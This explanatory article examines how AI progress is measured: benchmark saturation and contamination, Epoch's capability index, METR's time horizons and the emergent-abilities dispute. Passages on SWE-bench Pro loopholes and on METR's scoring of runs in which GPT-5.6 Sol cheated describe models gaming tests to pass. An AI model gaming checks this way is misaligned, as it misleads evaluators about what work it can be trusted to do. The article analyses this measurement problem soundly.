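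When a test has a fixed budget, an AI may fail only because the budget ran out. On MirrorCode, a test in which AI has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, the best systems could not finish the hardest tasks with up to about a billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Adamczewski, who developed the test, said on Epoch AI's podcast that his best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens.

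### Training for the test and cheating on it

Developers can train a model on the kind of task in a test without using any of its questions, much as a pupil can practise with past papers. The model does get better at such tasks, but the score misleads people who take it as evidence of something broader, such as general mathematical ability.

Zhang and colleagues looked for changes in scores that greater computing power could not explain. They estimated the best score open-weight models could reach with a given amount of computation in their initial training, then checked whether later models beat it. The estimate held up well on four of six tests, including GPQA, but newer models kept beating it on the hardest problems from MATH.

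They also estimated the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards:

| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 15% | 52% |

Training aimed at mathematics could produce this pattern, but so could better general methods that happen to help most with mathematics. Developers can also use different amounts of computation to train models of the same size. Still, a timeline of only mathematics tests would probably overstate how fast AI was improving at everything else. If developers focused more on such tests each year, the timeline could show acceleration in mathematics while other abilities improved at a steady pace.

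Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that their makers trained them specifically to score well on GSM8K.

A system can also cheat, which earns it the mark without doing the task. On SWE-bench Pro, some tasks have tests so weak that a partial fix could pass them. If 9.4% of tasks have such tests, they could add at most about nine points to a model's score. If every model exploited a loophole equally, scores would be higher but would not rise faster. But more capable models may be better at finding loopholes, and training that rewards passing tests may teach them to look for them. The bias would then grow with ability and make progress look faster than it is.

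### What a fair comparison has to keep the same

A fair comparison over time needs the same questions, official answers and marking rules for both systems. If any of these are corrected, testers have to re-mark the old answers or rerun the old models. They should also keep the harness, tools, number of attempts and budget per question the same, or report results for both setups, as the ARC Prize Foundation did. The Center for AI Safety does part of this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by testing every model in the same setup, though that can't fix the broken tasks.

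Neither system should have seen the questions in training, which is hard to ensure when the same questions are used for years. Keeping the questions private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one. Questions from new contests avoid most of the problem, as long as evaluators use human results to adjust for changes in difficulty. Open conjectures are another option until someone publishes a solution.

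Readers often can't check whether a comparison meets these conditions. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined reported the budget for getting the best performance out of a model, although independent reviewers often disagreed about how to classify the documents. Without such details, a series of scores from one organization that ran all the models itself is usually a safer guide to pace than a list of developers' best scores. The organization still has to say when it changes its software.

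## How can results on different tests be put on one scale?

No single test covers the whole period since GPT-2. Even when one organization runs every model itself, its series of results ends when the test saturates. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, so the test couldn't show which was better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to, so it would be little help in comparing them.

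Schools have long had a similar problem comparing pupils who sit different exams. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The same idea works for AI if some models have taken more than one test, because their results show how the tests compare in difficulty.

### Three models and two tests

Suppose models A and B take both an easy test and a hard one, and a later model, C, takes only the hard one.

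| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

We assume the logit of a score (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer) equals the test's slope times the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. The scale needs a zero and a unit, so we give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's ability is then the logit of its score on the easy test, which is 0 for A and about 1 for B.

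On the hard test, A's logit is about −3 and B's is about −1. B's ability is one unit higher than A's, so the hard test has a slope of 2. At that slope, B is half a unit below the ability needed to score 50%, so the test's difficulty is 1.5. C's logit is about 1, which puts its ability half a unit above the difficulty, at 2.

C never took the easy test, but we can now predict that it would score 88%. We can also see that the three models are evenly spaced, which is hard to tell from either test alone. Scores on the hard test rise by 22 points and then by 46, which looks like a speed-up, while on the easy test they would rise by 23 and then by 15, which looks like a slowdown.

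This conclusion depends heavily on A's 5%. If A had been lucky and scored 10%, we would estimate the hard test's slope at about 1.2 and C's ability at about 2.7. The second step would then seem two-thirds longer than the first. If A had never taken the hard test, we couldn't calculate the slope. A real analysis needs many models with overlapping results, so that lucky and unlucky scores roughly cancel out.

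### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their equation is the one from the example, written for the score itself:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α is the same as the steepness, a, in the formula for how long a test lasts under steady progress.

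The data consisted of 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and collected other results from outside sources. The team left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model would do little to connect the benchmarks.

A computer then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicted the scores, and kept adjusting these values to reduce the sum of the squared errors. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates from becoming extreme. The calculation uses no release dates or information about computing power, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

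The scores alone don't determine the scale. If we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same because the gaps between capabilities and difficulties don't change. The predicted scores also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the same equation with more convenient numbers. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, they score 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

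The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. The exceptions are the two anchor models, whose values are fixed by definition. Every other model's range describes its position relative to them. The current version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

### Checks on the method

The method puts models in a believable order, such as GPT-5 above o3. It also reproduces most of the scores it was fitted to. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

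As a harder check, Ho and colleagues used capability to predict a measure outside their data, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

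The team also looked for signs that companies had tuned their models to particular tests. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on those they hadn't. The difference equals about two and a half months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

From 2023 on, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on one or two tests. Earlier models have far fewer results, and including them lowers the estimate to 0.42.

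The method put GPT-5 about 1.0 units above GPT-4, and GPT-4 only 0.6 above GPT-3, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump feel smaller, but they warn that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable.

ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale but different slopes. A model has to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML. If models gain 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points a year, that would take one year on ARC-AGI-1 and nearly three on WeirdML.

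Ho and colleagues then tested how quickly the method would detect a speed-up in progress. They simulated AI's pace doubling at the start of 2027, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They tested each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months.

But in simulations where the pace never changed, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Finding one is therefore a reason to look more closely, but weak evidence by itself. The team says much the same, and notes that in the real data the method found a near-doubling of the pace, starting in April 2024.

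### What fixes the size of a point

The deepest problem with any such scale is that more data can't tell us how big a point should be. Suppose we replace every capability C with X = e^C and every difficulty D with Y = e^D. The equation becomes:

score = X^α ÷ (X^α + Y^α)

Both scales give exactly the same prediction for every model on every test. But a series of models that improves steadily on the first scale, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, accelerates on the second, from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4 to 20. No test result could show which scale is right. Any other rescaling that keeps the models in the same order would also work, provided that we changed the equation to match.

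Real models show the same effect. The table shows the most capable model in Ho and colleagues' published list at each of three dates, about eight and a half months apart. I chose only the dates. The capability values are theirs, as are the equations that convert them into a time horizon and an expected WinoGrande score.

| Date | Best model listed | Capability | Time horizon | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
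| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 5 minutes | 84.2% |
| November 2024 | o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes | 89.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 93.4% |
| First gain | | 0.49 | 25 minutes | 5.5 points |
| Second gain | | 0.49 | 151 minutes | 3.7 points |

Progress is steady when measured in units of capability, speeds up sharply when measured in minutes, and slows down when measured in WinoGrande points. Choosing other dates would make the first column less even, but the columns would still show this contrast.

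Epoch AI describes ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It treats a change in the trend's slope as a change in the pace of progress, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure has equal steps. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, the post says, whereas ECI's intervals, like those of IQ, are "dictated by modelling assumptions".

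The post is right that the equal steps are an assumption. The assumption is useful for predicting scores, because a one-point gain in ECI always multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. But someone who wants to know how much human work AI can take over has good reason to prefer a scale in minutes. The close match between capability and the time horizon doesn't show which scale is better, because Ho and colleagues compared capability with the logarithm of the horizon, and using the logarithm is also a choice of scale.

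Some findings don't depend on the choice of scale. Stretching the scale can't change which of two models is better or when one passed another. A smooth stretch also can't hide a sudden change of pace. If progress doubles in speed overnight, the scale is stretched by almost the same amount just before and just after, so the speed doubles on the new scale too. A gradual acceleration over several years, however, may disappear on the new scale. In practice, sudden and gradual accelerations can be hard to tell apart because only a few models a year set new records.

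### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether the choice of measure could make progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and wrote that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

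Adding two four-digit numbers, for example, can be scored in two ways. *Exact accuracy* gives a mark only if the whole answer is right. *Edit distance* counts how many changes would turn the model's answer into the right one, so a nearly correct answer scores better than a wild guess. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reproduces charts in which exact accuracy jumps while edit distance improves more gradually.

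Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the fifth power.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | |
| 60% | 8% | 5 points |
| 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| 90% | 59% | 26 points |
| 100% | 100% | 41 points |

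The model improves by the same amount each time, but its exact accuracy rises faster and faster. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with 3% accuracy would get every sum wrong on a 20-sum test slightly more than half the time, and researchers might conclude that it couldn't add at all. The Decoder quotes Schaeffer and colleagues, who gave small tests as a second cause of such jumps, along with the small number of large models tested.

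Some jumps remain even under a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, for models at different stages of training. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the *Brier score*, which measures the error in its predicted probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's *pre-training loss*, its error in predicting the next word, fell below a certain level. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

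The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scores can jump without a jump in ability, and the later work showed that the scoring method sometimes doesn't fully explain the jump. Exact accuracy may still be the right measure for someone who needs correct invoices, since one wrong digit makes a total wrong.

The school and PhD milestones have the same weakness as exact accuracy, but in a more extreme form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a pass mark makes a smoothly rising score look like a jump.

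### When the set of tests changes

A combined index has to keep adding tests because the old ones saturate. Ho and colleagues used 38 tests, and by June 2026 ECI used 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

The anchors can spread such changes across the scale. Suppose new tests show that the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 10% smaller than it seemed, while every other gap stays the same. Because ECI fixes that gap at 20 points, the other gaps would all grow by about 11% on its scale. Progress after GPT-5 would then look faster than it did the month before.

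Few models do well on the hardest new tests at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these tests are. The first model to get a good score could therefore receive too much credit until more results come in.

The index also depends on which abilities the tests cover. Ho and colleagues' method uses a benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The choice of tests can also affect whether progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, based on WeirdML.

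### One ability or several

A single scale makes sense only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. Krakauer tested this with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted average of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. Psychologists use similar methods to study general intelligence in people.

For 19 models and five tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and a programming test called HumanEval), Krakauer found that one such average captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for people. This supports a single scale, but less strongly than it seems to, because part of the 90% comes from the passage of time. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so scores on different tests rise together, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age without one causing the other.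 After Krakauer removed the average trend over time from each test, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high.

The common factor may also be getting weaker. It captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specializing their models in different ways. But each period had only seven models with complete results, too few to be confident about the size of the fall. For models from September 2024 on, he found hints of a second factor that separates reasoning from recall, but he had only four models and couldn't confirm it.

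Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others, because most correlations between tests turn negative once he removes the common factor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the factor tends to make the correlations negative anyway. The factor is a nearly equally weighted average of the five test scores, so the remainders after subtracting it must add up to about zero, and when one is high, others have to be low. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

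The correlations he calculated after removing only the time trend don't have this problem, and all of them are positive. The weakest, at 0.47, is between GSM8K and GPQA, the tests most often used for middle-school and PhD level. GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA at 0.86. A single index can still give a distance between GSM8K and GPQA, but that distance combines abilities that didn't improve closely together.

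Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern among companies. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image-based test GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which means it does as well in mathematics as a generally stronger model would be expected to.

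## What does progress look like when measured in hours of human work?

METR's time horizon measures progress in hours of skilled human work, whereas a point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work or how long it takes to finish the task.

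### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They wanted one scale for every major model since GPT-2, a range that no single test covers, so they combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all:

| Set | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA, single steps from a software developer's work | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
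| HCAST, a varied set of software tasks | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench, research engineering in machine learning | 7 | 8 hours |

One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is called "run.sh". One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

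The people who did the tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. To set each task's length, they took the *geometric mean* of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

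Each model then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it act as an agent. A program scored every attempt, and the researchers converted the scores into success or failure. On RE-Bench, for instance, a model succeeded if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours.

### The curve for one model

METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

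logit(chance of success) = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The equation has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues used, but the measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes people rather than how models perform on it.

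METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR fits its curve of success rate against task length using hundreds of results, but these two points are enough to reconstruct it. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes. The longer task is about 3.4 doublings of the shorter one, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third.

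| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |

The curve of success rate against task length is surprisingly flat. It implies that Opus 4.5 should manage nearly a third of tasks that take a person more than 19 hours, but reach 95% only on tasks of less than two minutes. The two-minute figure is uncertain because Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates.

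A flat curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small errors in the success rate. If the tasks happened to suit Opus 4.5 and raised its success rate from 50% to 55% on those that take people nearly five hours, its estimated horizon would rise by about 40%.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the *doubling time*, or how long the horizon takes to double. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

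We can roughly check this using the first and last models in the series. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, which is a little over six months per doubling. The fitted doubling time is longer because o3 was above the trend line.

On this logarithmic scale, going from four hours to eight is as much progress as going from one to two, so progress speeds up only if the doubling time gets shorter.

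Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and they wrote that progress might have been faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and calculated doubling times for different periods. The yearly growth in the last column follows from the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
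|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time since 2024 is less than half the 196 days for the whole period, a large acceleration by this measure. But it depends on fewer models, mostly recent ones whose time horizons are hard to measure. The 196-day figure also mixes old and new estimates, because METR retested only 14 of the 33 models. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed different software. For the retested models, most new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

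Two months later METR found a mistake in its own *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR (2026), fixing it shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the pace since 2023. The published horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026 to about 12 hours by April.

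The correction seems to have made little difference to the trend since 2023. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's corrected horizons for several well-known models. Together with the original estimate for GPT-2, they show the doubling time shrinking from one model to the next. I calculated the last column from the dates and horizons.

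| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

Epoch AI has since run a formal test for acceleration on METR's series. The table can't replace such a test because each number in its last column depends on only two models.

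### How the measure ran out of tasks

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If we take GPT-5's three hours as exact, a true value of 5 hours would mean the doubling time had risen to about eight months, and 66 hours would mean it had fallen to about six weeks. The most recent step could therefore be a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

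The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Only 14 took eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 raised that number to 31, but Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest tasks.

When a model succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data to find the 50% point. Suppose METR's longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds on 60% of them. If each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a third, as for Opus 4.5, the model's horizon is 32 hours. If each doubling halves the odds, the horizon is 24 hours, and if it cuts them by only a fifth, 56 hours. All three estimates fit the same results, so the choice between them depends on assumptions about the curve.

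Kwa and colleagues gave a good answer to such worries in 2025. If tasks of a certain length are unusually easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. That argument is weaker for the longest tasks, which have a large effect on the newest models' horizons but little effect on GPT-4's, since GPT-4 would have failed them even if they were slightly too easy.

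METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but gave the model's horizon only as "at least 16 hours" for this reason. That is longer than the estimate for Opus 4.6, but we can't work out how fast horizons were growing from a lower bound. Progress in early 2026 was modest if the true figure was 17 hours and extraordinary if it was 60.

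Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated three values in June 2026, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats its way to a pass in three and fails in three. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, its horizon would be:

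| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| leave them out | 57% | 26 hours |
| count them as successes | 70% | 68 hours |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures makes sense if we want to know what work the model can be trusted to do. But this can underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. If newer models cheat more often, how we count cheating also affects the doubling time.

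### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It evaluates publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research, which the full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". It supplements the time horizon with an index called MCI.

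*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. It also reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. That is rapid progress on METR's scale, but it would be acceleration only if the doubling time had shortened further.

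Longer tasks should help with the problem of models solving nearly every task, but measuring how long people take on them requires many hours of work. If four people each spent a working month (167 hours) on a single task, that would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time in the original study. As tasks get longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

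Some of the new tasks require judgment, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer and is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to become clear.

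Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticized inflated claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. Poor results on a new kind of task show that models lack an ability now. To measure how quickly they are gaining it, METR would have to test older or later models on the same tasks.

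### Are the tasks too tidy?

Nathan Witkin thinks METR's chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. In *Against the METR graph*, he points to differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Lee adds that in real workplaces it's sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

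Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. So results on tidy tasks may overstate how much AI can do without overstating how fast it is improving.

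That reply is only partial, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be slower on the full range of work that software engineers do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that companies' records of their own research tasks show much shorter horizons than METR's chart, citing figures such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

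### Whose hours?

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR's data partly support this objection. Of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded, and METR doesn't count the failures when it estimates a task's length. People who succeed are probably faster than those who fail, so some tasks may take a typical professional longer than METR estimates.

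Experience with the particular code matters more. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on a few problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and AI agents performed about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. A model with a three-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of 10 to 36 minutes based on the maintainers' times. The shorter horizon is the relevant one for a company that wants to know whether AI can replace its experienced staff.

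Dividing every horizon by five would leave the measured pace unchanged, as a constant bias in test scores would. At seven months per doubling, each milestone would come about 16 months later. An error that differs between short and long tasks, however, could distort the pace.

When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. A likely reason is that the benchmark's task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. They suggest that these estimates may be especially low for the easier tasks. That would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks, making models seem to improve faster than they did.

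Time Horizon 1.1 added tasks but did not solve the shortage of good timings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Researchers' estimates covered about 12% of the original set.

### Half the time, and the meaning of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's tasks and technical report but says METR's publicity dropped the report's careful qualifications. METR's *Notes* include a January 2026 response in which Thomas Kwa corrected misinterpretations of the time horizon and set out its limitations.

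Marcus also questions the 50% standard. An assistant that fails half its tasks is of limited use unless someone can easily spot the failures. METR responds with the 80% horizon, which was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the original study. But it doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, so the choice of standard at first made almost no difference to the measured pace of progress.

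The choice of reliability threshold mattered more later, when METR measured Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models. Someone who needed 80% reliability could reasonably have said that progress had stalled, while others celebrated the record.

Marcus's deeper objection is to using human time as a measure of difficulty. A model can fail at a task that takes a person seconds, yet easily do routine work that takes a person days. Human time is still a good guide to difficulty within METR's own tasks, where it accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

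Human time is a much poorer guide across different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons on visual computer-use tasks, such as clicking through websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

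Even within software, equal multiples of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty, though METR fits its curve as if they were. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fitting. They found that difficulty rises fairly evenly over most of the scale but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

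Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that some of the apparent acceleration after 2022 may not reflect faster gains in ability. Most of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes happened in the flat part of the scale, which makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than in the years before. The flat part can't explain why horizons grew even faster after o1, because the best models were past it by then.

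The flat part also covers the range between the school and PhD tests. In the timed exercise with GSM8K, people solved about one problem every four minutes. Nobody has published comparable times for specialists on GPQA, but if they need half an hour per question, that is about three doublings from four minutes, or 20 months of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025. GPT-4 passed 90% on GSM8K 18 months before o1 outscored the experts on GPQA. If the pattern in METR's software tasks also holds for science questions, the two tests were closer in difficulty than the difference in human times implies, and AI could have gone from one to the other quickly without its progress speeding up.

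## Has the rate of progress itself risen?

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024, but some of that speed-up may arise because longer tasks are hardly any harder over part of METR's range of task lengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a second measure of the pace, since it combines dozens of benchmarks and doesn't depend on measuring how long tasks take people.

### The trend in ECI

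In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier score on ECI grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Epoch's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi mentions newer models from OpenAI and Google.

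The last column of this table follows from the dates and scores.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

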